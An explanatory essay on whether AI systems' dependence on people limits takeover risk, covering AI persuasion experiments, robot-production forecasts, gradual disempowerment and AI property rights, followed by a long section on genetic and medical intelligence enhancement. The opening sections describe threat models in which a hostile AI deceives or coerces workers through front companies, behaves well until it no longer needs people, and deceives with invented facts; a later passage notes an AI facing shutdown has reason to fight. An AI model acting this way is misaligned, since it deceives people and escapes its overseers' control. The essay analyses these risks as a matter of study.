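Almost any goal an AI system might have requires it to keep running. If people supply its electricity and spare parts, it would soon stop running if it killed them, so a system that plans ahead has a reason to keep them alive. Cotra accepts a version of this argument in a post republished on the EA Forum in January 2026, writing that AI systems would destroy themselves if they killed everyone before they could survive alone.

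This dependence is a good reason to think that a system with long-term plans would not deliberately cause human extinction in the next few years. It offers much less protection against other harms. Plantation owners depended on the people they enslaved and still treated them badly. Cotra herself thinks that AI systems could take and keep control of the world while still relying on people for important physical tasks.

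AI systems' dependence on some people also doesn't protect everyone. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guesses that sustaining the present population of AI systems takes tens of millions of people. Fifty million would be about 0.6 per cent of humanity. The number needed will also fall as automation spreads. Cotra points out that once it is down to thousands or hundreds, an AI system might need only a few people whom it had coerced or who wanted to help.

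Those people would not have to know they were helping an AI system. A technician who repairs a transformer may never ask who ordered the work. The system could pay her through an ordinary-looking company or lie about the purpose of the job. Others might help knowingly because they expected a reward, had become attached to the system, or thought it deserved to win.

Refusing to cooperate would also harm people, because the power station that supplies a data centre may supply a hospital too. A crew that walks out achieves little if another replaces it. The workers would have to agree that the system was dangerous and act together, while the system could be talking to each of them separately.

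A hostile AI system that depends on people also has a reason to wait. If it needs them for ten more years, it does best to behave well until then, so its good behaviour would be weak evidence of what it would do afterwards.

### How persuasive AI is

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, using 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

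The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win up to £1,000. Some later came back for coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. A further experiment tested professional canvassers. Across the experiments on attitudes, the average shifts were as follows:

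| Persuader | Shift in agreement compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart, so an AI could deceive people with invented facts and lose little persuasiveness.

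In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Most of the effect had faded by September 2026. Among people who answered again five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

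Fading would matter little if an AI system needed someone to act only once, such as by approving an order. Keeping thousands of workers on its side would take repeated contact, which a system in daily use would have. But the participants were volunteers in paid surveys, and giving away a few pence is very different from risking a job or prison. The researchers also told the AI to persuade people, so the experiments are evidence of its ability, not of what it would try unprompted.

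### Self-sufficient AI

Cotra calls AI *self-sufficient* if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human had suddenly died. On the EA Forum, she writes that the systems could for a while make their software more efficient and fit more copies onto the same chips. Eventually they would need more hardware, so they would have to run everything from quartz mines to chip factories and power stations. They would also have to replace materials that ran out and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

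AI that could run every power station wouldn't be self-sufficient if people still ran them, because suddenly losing those people might leave too few robots to keep the grid working. Cotra expects only a short gap between AI being able to do a job and actually doing it, because AI companies and chipmakers would race to automate their own work. She doubts regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption in the AI industry by more than a couple of years. She thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten.

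Lee puts the chance at under 10 per cent even within 20 years. In Cotra and Lee's debate, his median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens. He once reported on delivery robots, simple boxes on wheels that seemed ready to spread everywhere. Six years later the company behind them was much bigger, but the robots still weren't everywhere, even though he doesn't think they needed a big technical breakthrough.

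Lee expects robots that can replace people to be much harder to build. A human hand has a huge number of touch sensors and heals when it is cut, and a human body can work for decades. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week because an elbow motor wears out isn't worth buying for most jobs. Lee also doubts that AI could learn everything it needed from books. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and manuals behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because much of what the workers know is not written down.

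Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this unwritten knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that more intelligent systems could work out the rest by experiment. She suspects that today's humanoid robots are not very useful mainly because they have bad "brains", which AI research is improving quickly. If so, better software would make existing robots much more useful. Lee thinks their bodies are far from good enough as well, which would mean that somebody still has to invent the hardware. His experience with delivery robots suggests that selling it in large numbers would then take many more years. Cotra also thinks that very intelligent systems might skip ordinary robots and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, though Lee thinks that could take decades.

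Lee and Cotra disagree less about a weaker form of independence. Lee can imagine an AI running a whole society through people who wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions exactly. He thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can replace those people, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. He believes it would take tens of millions of workers around the world, because a mine in Chile, for example, needs someone there to do the 1 per cent of the work that its machines can't. Cotra suggests that thousands of people might be enough if millions of robots did the rest. Nobody has counted how many workers would be needed, and she would like someone to map the whole production chain and track the number each year.

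### How fast robots could multiply

The world produced about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI. It also produced about 570,000 robotic arms, 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots, most of them vacuum cleaners. Humanoid output is doubling every six months, but from a tiny base, and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity.

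Denain and Rivière found that most humanoid robot components are plentiful. The scarcest are precision reducers, gear units that trade a motor's speed for turning force. Each humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them, and the world makes enough for about 500,000 robots a year. New factories take six to nine months to build in China with unlimited funding, and two years or more in most Western countries.

They then imagined that robots became able to do most manual work and that demand exploded at the end of 2027. They think factories could clearly be producing 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. If the rate was 5 million and then doubled every year, factories would have built 100 million more by the end of 2034, about seven years after the breakthrough. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to that many cost-effective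 robots. This difference is fairly small compared with the 40 years between his median and Cotra's forecast, so most of Lee and Cotra's disagreement must be about when the breakthrough will come and how durable the robots will be.

Cotra says AI companies are already straining the capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer they rely on, and that TSMC isn't expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects in a year or two. This gives companies a strong reason to automate chip factories. Lee replies that the routine work there is probably automated already, and that the factories may instead be short of experts who know what to do when a machine goes wrong.

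Robots could also build robots. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note from Forethought that its authors call rough, describe three stages:

1. AI directs human workers. It watches through cameras, advises each worker and reorganises whole firms. Davidson and Hadshar estimate gains of about 2 times from better workers, 3 times from better firms and 2 times from office workers who switch to manual jobs, or roughly 10 times in all.
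2. Robots replace the workers and run the factories that make more robots. With today's physical technology and plenty of AI labour, the number of robots might double in about a year. The most recent doubling took six years.
3. Very small machines build things from the atomic scale up. Fruit flies have brains and can double their numbers in days, so Davidson and Hadshar think such machines might double in days or weeks.

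Robots get cheaper to make as factories produce more of them, which would speed up the second stage. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would double between one and five times before their growth rate doubled. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, as in the economy as a whole, and each of the first three doublings takes a year, the next three would take 18 months altogether and the three after that nine months. The world would then have 512 times as many robots after five and a quarter years.

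Damon Binder, a physicist who studies AI risks at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, reached a similar starting speed by another method in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He used US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. More factories would be little use now, because nobody would be free to work in them. If factories could also make the workers, the economy could put nearly everything into growth and double its physical output about once a year. If it reinvested only half, output would double every 20 months. In Forethought's podcast interview *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, Binder says output would still double roughly once a year under heavy regulation.

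The start would be slower. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double, and robot production to grow from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years. He assumes that AI can do all the cognitive work people do, and that such an AI could operate robots well enough to replace manual workers. Lee disputes the second assumption. The calculation is therefore a better guide to how fast the change would happen once it began than to when it will begin.

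In reply to Lee's point about the last 1 per cent of the work, Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, everyone whose job had disappeared could move to that task, and output could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. But AI would then still need people for most of this industrial explosion, which could make AI systems enormously powerful well before they became self-sufficient.

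### When states and firms stop needing people

Most people could lose their influence even if AI never became self-sufficient and no system ever rebelled. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call this *gradual disempowerment*. People have some explicit control over society, for instance as voters and consumers. They also have implicit control, because the economy, culture and the state have always needed them to take part. A firm that needs skilled workers has to offer tolerable conditions, and a government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has to keep enough people willing to pay and serve. Kulveit and colleagues argue that both kinds of control weaken as AI replaces people's work and thinking.

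David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, applied this to democracy in an interview that Wilbin summarised. He considers liberal democracy a historical aberration that arose because states needed free and educated citizens to compete economically and militarily. *The Intelligence Curse* draws a parallel with countries that live off oil or minerals, whose rulers can neglect the public because their money comes from those resources. AI could have the same effect wherever machines earn most of the income. Binder also fears that full automation could turn every state into a petrostate.

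Competition would push rulers and companies towards this result even if none of them wanted it. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working day and night at a job that pays $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. A firm that keeps its workers anyway will have higher costs than its rivals. Countries face the same pressure, because when an economy doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production.

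Changes in one part of society could also reinforce changes in another. Companies that no longer need workers have more money to lobby for looser rules and fewer employees to object. If AI produces most of what people read and watch, it may shape what they want from their government.

The comparison with oil shows a strong tendency, with exceptions. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it remained one. Rich countries also look after pensioners, who neither work nor fight. But pensioners can vote, and most have children who work and pay taxes. Nobody has seen how well a democracy treats its citizens when almost none of them work or pay taxes.

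### Resistance, ownership and trade

Some critics think people would notice what was happening and stop it. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes the problem worse. In their account, society slides towards disaster without serious opposition, whereas in the past people have organised against changes that harmed them. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to walk through it. He thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could provoke a social upheaval before the AI arrives.

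Past resistance to new technology is only partly reassuring. Strikers win concessions because their employers need them, and armies have sometimes ended a regime by refusing to fire on a crowd. Resistance to AI would therefore work best early, while people still had labour to withhold, but the danger would be less obvious then.

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the work on the industrial explosion, replies to Kulveit and colleagues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He guesses that gradual disempowerment is about a tenth as likely as a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power among a few people. He also argues that handing decisions to AI is not always bad, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and aligned AI might decide better and give them more effective control over what happens to them.

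On this view, people who lost their wages could still live on investments that their own AI systems managed for them. But many people own little or nothing, and an investor's income depends on a state that protects property. In a fully automated economy, someone who lost her savings could not go back to work, as she can today. It also matters whose instructions the aligned systems follow, because an AI that faithfully serves a tax office may not serve taxpayers.

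Trade might continue even if machines became better than people at everything, because of what economists call *comparative advantage*. Suppose that in an hour a robot can make 100 circuit boards or inspect 50 cables, while a person can make one board or inspect five cables. In the time each needs to inspect a cable, the robot could make two boards and the person only a fifth of one. If the robot's owner pays the person one board per inspection, the person earns five boards an hour instead of making one, and the owner gives up one board per inspection instead of two.

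However, the owner saves only five boards an hour. If training the person, keeping her safe and waiting for her cost more than that, the owner is better off without her. Cotra's idea of supremacy describes this situation, in which dealing with people costs more than their work is worth. A lower wage could make the trade worthwhile again, but the wage can't fall below what the person needs to live. Suppose the field that grows her food could instead power a second robot, which would make 100 boards an hour. Whoever controlled the robots would then gain far more by taking the field than by trading with her.

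Law could prevent AI systems from taking people's resources by force. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have proposed giving AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue. They reason that an AI whose owner can switch it off or retrain it at will has little to lose by fighting. If it can keep what it earns, years of peaceful trade may be worth more to it than a war it could lose.

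The proposal is most convincing while people and AI systems each have something the other needs and neither could win a conflict without heavy losses. But it would give AI systems the legal standing and money that they now depend on people for. They could then hire workers and buy chips openly, and people would have less to withhold if the bargain broke down.

If AI systems also ran the police and the army, the law would protect people only as long as those systems upheld it. They might uphold it out of self-interest, because systems with different goals would need a way to settle disputes, and taking people's property could make every other owner worry about losing theirs. But this would protect people only if the law still counted them as owners. Ancient Rome had detailed property and contract law that treated slaves as property.

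## How far genetics and medicine can raise human intelligence

The longer AI systems require human help, the more time people have to raise their own intelligence. How useful that time is depends partly on how large a gain biology allows. Parents can already pay to choose among embryos, for a gain of perhaps a few IQ points. Strong enhancement, meaning a gain of 30 to 50 points or more, would need at least one step that nobody can yet perform in humans.

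### Polygenic scores

Thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence, most of them only slightly. Researchers look for them by comparing the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people. A *polygenic score* adds up the variants a person carries, weighting each by how strongly it correlates with higher test results.

The usual measure of a score's accuracy is the share of the variance in IQ it explains. A score that explains 12 per cent has a correlation of about 0.35 with IQ, which is too weak to predict one person's IQ well. Among people with the same score, the standard deviation of IQ would still be about 14 points, compared with 15 in the whole population. Such a score is more useful for choosing among several candidates, because picking the one with the highest score raises the average result even when the predictor is weak.

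### Choosing among embryos

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) often produces several embryos, and the clinic transfers one or two of them to the womb. A laboratory can take a few cells from each embryo, read the DNA and calculate a score, so that the parents can pick the embryo with the highest one. The average benefit over a random choice is:

expected gain = expected maximum of *n* draws × spread among sibling embryos

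The first factor is 1.54, the average number of standard deviations by which the highest of ten random draws from a normal distribution exceeds the mean. The second factor is the standard deviation of *predicted* IQ among one couple's embryos. Only about half of the genetic variance in a population occurs between siblings, so if a score explains a share *r*² of the variance in IQ, this standard deviation is 15 × √(*r*²/2) points.

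Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, assumed a spread of 7.5 points. This is what the formula gives for a score that explains half of all variance in IQ, far more than any real score does. The table compares their idealised case with a score that explains 12 per cent, which has a spread of 3.7 points:

| Embryos to choose from | Expected maximum (SDs) | Gain with a spread of 7.5 points | Gain with a 12 per cent score |
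|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 | 11.9 |

Choosing from a thousand embryos instead of ten only about doubles the gain. Better genetic scores help more, but the gain rises with the square root of the variance they explain, so a score has to explain four times as much variance to double the gain.

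The figures in the last column are still too optimistic, because scores usually predict less well between siblings than between strangers. A score built from a whole population partly reflects family circumstances. If educated parents pass on certain variants and also fill the house with books, the weights given to those variants will include some of the effect of the books. Siblings share the house, so that part of the score doesn't help in choosing among embryos. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence, cognitive abilities* reports that scores explain up to 11 per cent of the variance in cognitive abilities among unrelated people, and that family-level effects are strongest for such traits. If a given difference in score predicted half as large a difference in IQ between siblings as between strangers, the gain from ten embryos would fall from 5.7 points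 to 2.8.

### Early tests

Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) tested the theory against data in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*. They paired the genomes of 919 young Greek men at random, as if the men were couples, and simulated each pair's offspring. Their polygenic score explained 4.3 per cent of the variance in cognitive ability. The best of ten simulated embryos had a predicted IQ about 3 points above average, and the best of five, a typical number for one IVF cycle, about 2.5 points.

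They also calculated how uncertain the result would be for one child. Even if a better score explained 15 per cent of the variance, a child of average parents, chosen from ten embryos, would have an expected IQ of 106, but the actual IQ could easily be anywhere between 88 and 125. The chance of an IQ below 100 would be about one in four.

Karavani and colleagues tested genetic scores on real people from 28 large families whose children had grown up. They used height, which the scores predict much better than they predict IQ. Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work* reports that the child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven families, and was shorter than the family average in five.

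Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, by the group that led the study, lists practical reasons to expect smaller gains. Older women produce fewer embryos, and some embryos that look healthy never lead to a birth. With the 12 per cent score, using the second-best of ten embryos instead of the best would reduce the gain from 5.7 points to 3.7. Parents may also want to select for other traits. Giving equal weight to four unrelated scores halves the gain on each, compared with selecting on that score alone. The scores also work considerably worse for people without European ancestry, since most of the data come from Europeans.

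### Newer scores and what companies claim

Scores have improved since 2019. In September 2026 Nucleus Genomics, an American company, launched a model that it said could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), this is the expected gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. But a couple without scores would choose more or less at random, so the gain should be measured against an average embryo. That gain is half as large, about 7 points with ten embryos and 5 with five, according to the company's own whitepaper.

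The arithmetic behind these figures is sound. Nucleus reports that its score explains about 19 per cent of the variance in cognitive ability in a test on siblings, and 15 × √(0.19/2) × 1.54 gives 7.1 points. It is harder to say whether 19 per cent is right. The figure comes from a short reasoning test in the UK Biobank, a large British health study, and Nucleus adjusted it upwards to allow for the test's unreliability. This correction is standard, and it makes sense here because genes affect ability, not luck on the day. But when people take the test twice, their results correlate at only about 0.6, so the uncorrected figure would be around 11 per cent. The test also consists of only a few minutes of verbal and numerical puzzles, so it measures something narrower than a full IQ test does.

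The geneticist Sasha Gusev had earlier estimated a lower ceiling. In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, he assumed that a score based on common variants could explain at most 14 per cent of the variation in IQ, which is the heritability measured within families. That limits the gain from choosing among ten embryos to about 6 points. For comparison, a person's IQ score differs by 8 points on average when they retake the test after 30 days. The writer Gwern Branwen had put the limit at 9 points in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, using estimates of how much common variants explain among unrelated people.

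Much of the difference between Gusev's and Nucleus's estimates may come from the correction for unreliable tests. If the tests behind Gusev's 14 per cent were as noisy as the Biobank's, correcting for that would raise his ceiling to about 23 per cent, or nearly 8 points. Nucleus's 7 points would then be possible, though close to the maximum.

Gusev also points out some unexplained results. In one analysis of IQ in the Biobank, the effects of variants in a child had a correlation of −0.59 with the effects associated with the same variants in the parents. Variants that seemed to raise a child's IQ tended to go with a lower IQ in the child when the parents carried them but didn't pass them on. Gusev thinks some unknown bias is distorting the scores, and he doesn't conclude that the genes really work in opposite directions. The possible bias is a reason for caution about using the scores to choose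 children.

Even if choosing embryos by genetic score raises IQ on average, the embryo with the highest score may not be the cleverest. If Nucleus's 19 per cent is right and siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.45, the sibling with the higher score in a pair would have the higher IQ about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. A week before the launch, the National Advertising Division, an American industry watchdog, recommended that Nucleus stop implying that its service could accurately determine which embryo would be the smartest. Nucleus said it would appeal.

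Even if the company's figures are right, embryo selection would change the number of geniuses very little. Only about one in 40 American births results from IVF. If all those children gained 7 IQ points, the number of Americans born each year with an IQ above 160 would rise by roughly 14 per cent, assuming their IQs would otherwise have followed the usual distribution. Shulman and Bostrom similarly concluded that embryo selection alone would have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years.

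### Eggs from stem cells, and repeated selection

The number of eggs limits ordinary embryo selection, so Shulman and Bostrom saw the most potential in making eggs and sperm from stem cells, which can become many other types of cell. Scientists would turn skin or blood cells into stem cells, then turn those into eggs. Japanese researchers have bred mice this way. If it worked in people, a couple could choose from a thousand embryos, although making and testing them all would cost money. By the formula, the best of a thousand would gain about 12 points with the 12 per cent score, or 15 with a score as good as Nucleus claims.

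Selecting repeatedly would achieve far more than selecting once from a bigger batch. In *iterated embryo selection*, the procedure would run as follows:

1. Scientists make stem cells from several donors and turn them into eggs and sperm.
2. They create embryos, read their DNA and keep the highest-scoring ones.
3. They take stem cells from these embryos and make new eggs and sperm.
4. They cross the best embryos from different families and select again.
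5. After several rounds, a doctor transfers one of the final embryos to a womb.

Because no child is born between rounds, a generation could take months instead of 25 years. Five rounds of choosing the best of ten would add 57 points with Shulman and Bostrom's idealised spread, or 28 with the 12 per cent score. The real gain would be lower, because each round uses up some of the variation. Scores also become less accurate over the rounds, because most variants in a score have no effect themselves but sit near one that does, and each new mixing of the DNA separates some of these pairs.

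If every round crossed unrelated lines, the child of the fifth round would descend from 32 donors, each contributing about 3 per cent of the genome. Many couples would probably not regard such a child as theirs. *Iterated embryo selection*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia, reports surveys in which 13 to 28 per cent of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence at all. It also cites Shulman and Bostrom, who note that IVF was about as unpopular until the first IVF baby was born in 1978, and that approval then rose sharply.

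### Selecting chromosomes

A couple could get a large gain in their child's intelligence without other donors if scientists could select chromosomes individually. People have 23 pairs of chromosomes, and each parent passes on one chromosome from every pair, usually a mixture of the two. Choosing among embryos means accepting an embryo's bad chromosomes along with its good ones, but selecting chromosomes individually would let scientists pick the better one from each of the parents' 46 pairs.

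Choosing the best of ten embryos raises the polygenic score by about 1.1 standard deviations. Picking the better chromosome of every pair would raise it by about 3.7, according to a rough calculation that allows for the chromosomes' different sizes. With a score that explains 12 per cent of the variance in IQ, chromosome selection would add about 19 IQ points, compared with 5.7 for embryo selection.

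In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen, the mathematician who wants many people at +7 SD, also describes "iterated meiotic selection". Meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, shuffles each pair of chromosomes and passes on one chromosome from each pair. Scientists would make cells do this in a dish, keep those with the best half-sets of chromosomes, combine them into full sets and repeat the process, without creating any embryos until the end. He estimates that this could raise a polygenic score by more than ten standard deviations in a few months, for very roughly $100,000. But scientists would first have to find a way to put cells through meiosis and keep them growing in culture.

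### Editing embryos

Scientists could also change variants directly. Older gene-editing methods cut both strands of the DNA, and the cell's repairs can go badly wrong. *Base editing* changes one DNA letter without cutting both strands. In 2025 doctors used it to treat a baby with a potentially lethal genetic disorder (The Irish Times, *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions*, 2026). That treatment altered only some of the baby's cells. An edit to an early embryo could reach every cell, including those that later form eggs or sperm, so the child might pass the edit on.

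In June 2026, Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University reported base editing in healthy human embryos donated by fertility patients. According to Huxiu's *科学家精确编辑人类胚胎基因，引发“定制婴儿”争议* (2026), the team edited a gene that affects cholesterol and a pair of genes involved in blood disorders. It saw none of the chromosome damage or large deletions that earlier methods had caused, and many embryos developed normally for several days. But in nearly 80 per cent of them, the edits differed from cell to cell, so a doctor who tested a few cells wouldn't know what the rest contained. Egli opposes using the technique for enhancement.

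Intelligence would require far more edits. If, for illustration, a typical variant added a tenth of an IQ point, a gain of 30 points would take 300 edits, or more if some of the edited variants were only near the ones that affect intelligence. If each edit had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing serious damage, 300 edits would seriously damage about a quarter of embryos.

Editing stem cells instead would let scientists check their work. They could grow many copies of a cell, read the whole genome and discard any with damage. They would then have to turn the edited cell into a healthy child, which is also the problem with laboratory-made eggs and selected chromosomes.

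### Fifty points, and the step nobody has solved

Benson-Tilsen calculates that these methods could add about 50 IQ points:

1. Polygenic scores explain more than 12 per cent of the variance in IQ. He rounds this down to a ninth.
2. The correlation between score and IQ is then √(1/9), or a third.
3. Scientists raise a genome's score by ten standard deviations.
4. IQ rises by a third of that, 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points.

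A genome ten standard deviations above average for IQ would occur by chance about once in 10<sup>23</sup> births, but it needs far fewer than all the variants that raise IQ. If each variant is like a coin toss, with heads for the version that raises IQ, a thousand tosses give 500 heads on average, with a standard deviation of about 16. Ten standard deviations above average is then about 658 heads out of 1,000.

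The weak point is the assumption that IQ keeps rising with the genetic score at the same rate. Researchers have tested this only within the range of scores found in living people. Animal breeding gives some reason to think a trait can move far beyond its original range. Commercial chickens in 2005 grew to more than four times the weight of a 1957 breed at the same age. But the fast growth brought weak legs and heart trouble, and although breeders could correct their mistakes in the next generation, the birds they had already bred suffered from them.

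The calculation also uses a score's accuracy in the general population. If the effects were half as large between siblings, the gain would be 25 points, short of strong enhancement. A score that really explained 19 per cent of the variation in IQ would give 65 points. For children of average parents, both results fall well short of Benson-Tilsen's target of +7 SD. If each standard deviation of score adds a third of a standard deviation of IQ, reaching that target would take a score 21 standard deviations above average. Exceptionally gifted parents would need less, and more accurate scores would help everyone.

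Benson-Tilsen considers the problem of choosing a genome "already solved well enough" and thinks making a cell with that genome is probably not very hard. In his view, the main obstacle is the cell's *epigenetic state*, the pattern of chemical marks on the DNA and its packaging that switches genes on and off. Eggs and sperm carry different marks, and for a small number of genes, only the mother's copy or only the father's should be active. A stem cell grown in a dish, with chromosomes from many rounds of selection, won't reliably have the right pattern. Mistakes can kill an embryo or cause serious developmental disorders.

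Scientists don't fully understand which pattern of marks on the chromosomes leads to healthy development, or how to produce it. Taking chromosomes from natural eggs and sperm, which already carry the right marks, might avoid the problem. That would favour methods that move whole chromosomes over those that grow cells in a dish for months. But scientists would have to identify the best chromosomes without destroying them, and then assemble them in one cell.

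### Treatments for adults

An adult who became more intelligent could start work on alignment immediately, so even a smaller gain might be more useful. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic ceiling for editing genes in the adult brain is 2 to 3 standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points, though this is his judgement and isn't derived from data. Many of the relevant genes are active only while the brain is developing. The editing molecules would also have to get into billions of brain cells, and they would fail to reach many of them and damage the DNA of others.

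He also mentions signalling molecules that might restore a childlike ability to learn, and transplants of more than 100 million laboratory-grown neurons. These would add only about 0.1 per cent to the brain's total, so the benefit would depend on where they went and how well they connected. Human brain tissue has connected with mouse brains, but nobody knows how to grow neurons of high enough quality. The periods when the brain learns most easily may also have ended permanently.

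The effects of existing treatments are small:

- **Drugs:** Roberts and colleagues, who pooled trials of stimulants in healthy adults in 2020, found that methylphenidate (Ritalin) improved test results by 0.21 standard deviations and modafinil by 0.12. If these gains applied to IQ, they would be worth about 3 and 2 points. But the benefit of methylphenidate was mostly in memory and attention. Dextroamphetamine had no clear effect.
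- **Electrical stimulation:** A 2015 review by Horvath, Forte and Carter found no reliable effect on thinking from a single session of weak direct current. Later reviews of other types of current have reported modest gains on some tasks.
- **Brain training:** Sala, Gobet and colleagues compared earlier reviews in 2019. People improved at tasks like the ones they had practised, but the effect on other abilities was close to zero once the comparison groups also had something to practise.
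- **Education:** Ritchie and Tucker-Drob estimated in 2018 that each extra year of schooling adds 1 to 5 IQ points. Some of this may be skill at tests, and most future researchers already spend twenty years in education.

Benson-Tilsen calls most such methods "weaksauce". He supports removing lead from children's surroundings, which protects intelligence but can't raise the highest level people reach. He also doubts that stimulation would produce deeper insights, because people already think at their best sometimes. It might bring them closer to that level more often, which could still be useful to a researcher.

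### Algernon's law

*Algernon's law* gives a general reason to expect simple treatments to disappoint. It is named after Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, in which an operation makes a mouse and then a man briefly brilliant. In Benson-Tilsen's rough statement of the law, if evolution could have made a change to the human brain but didn't, the change probably doesn't help people pass on their genes, and may hinder them. If intelligence helped our ancestors to have surviving children, an easy way of increasing it should already be in our genes, unless it had some other drawback.

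The argument is strongest against drugs. The brain makes its own stimulating chemicals, and a small mutation could have increased them. Since evolution didn't increase them, higher levels probably do harm, such as reducing sleep or making it harder to stop concentrating when a predator appears.

But it has several exceptions. One is a change that evolution couldn't make, such as connecting a brain to a computer. Another is a change whose drawback no longer matters. Someone whose brain used more energy might have starved 50,000 years ago, but today she could eat more. People may also want changes that evolution would select against. A gene that made someone a better mathematician but led her to have fewer children would tend to disappear, though she might be glad to have it.

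Polygenic selection makes use of another exception. New mutations appear in every generation, and most of those that matter are slightly harmful. Natural selection removes them slowly, so everyone carries many of them. Selecting against these variants would speed up their removal. Very intelligent people exist and are generally healthy, which fits this explanation.

But some genetic variants probably remain common because they have advantages as well as disadvantages. Carmi Lab warns that a genetic tendency towards higher IQ is associated with higher risks of anorexia and autism. A gain of a few IQ points would change such risks only slightly, but a genome ten standard deviations above average might change them a lot. Scientists could also select against the known risks, which would reduce the gain in IQ, but they can't select against risks they haven't discovered.

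### Companies, births and the law

Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus now sell polygenic selection to IVF patients (Live Science, 2026). Not all of them offer scores for intelligence, but Herasight does, along with scores for height and longevity (Stein, 2026, *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits*). Nucleus had raised about $32 million by early 2025. Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* gives the price of Nucleus's first embryo service as $5,999, not including IVF.

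Doctors' organisations remain opposed to polygenic screening of embryos. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine called it "a nascent and unproven technology that should not be used clinically at this time". The first children screened this way were born around 2020, and the screening was mainly for disease. They are too young for anyone to measure their adult intelligence, and no trial has compared them with children from randomly chosen embryos. The predicted gains in intelligence are therefore based on studies of adult siblings and on simulations.

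The law treats selection much more leniently than editing. Embryo screening is legal in the United States, and no federal law stops parents from choosing embryos by predicted IQ. Progress Educational Trust's *Genetic screening of embryos may not lead to smarter babies* explains that Britain allows screening only to prevent serious diseases. Germany has similar restrictions. Couples from either country who can afford it could still have treatment in the United States.

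Dozens of countries prohibit editing embryos to produce "better" children. China tightened its laws after the scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had created the first gene-edited babies, twin girls he had tried to make resistant to HIV. A court sent him to prison for three years, and implanting an edited embryo has been a crime there since 2021. The United States has no such criminal ban, but Congress prevents the drug regulator from considering applications for trials that would lead to a birth. It also denies federal money to research that destroys or endangers embryos, so Egli's team relied on private funding, including money from companies.

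Private investors have started to fund research on embryo editing. In 2025 an American start-up called Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether the procedure could be made safe. The company says it wants to prevent disease, but its work would also help anyone who later wanted to edit for intelligence, because both uses need accurate editing and embryos whose cells all carry the same changes.

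## What brain implants, AI assistants and brain emulation can add

Children with enhanced genes would need about two decades before they could do research. Brain implants, or AI systems consulted on a screen, could help people who are already researchers. A more distant possibility is to copy a whole brain into a computer and improve the copy.

### What implants can do now

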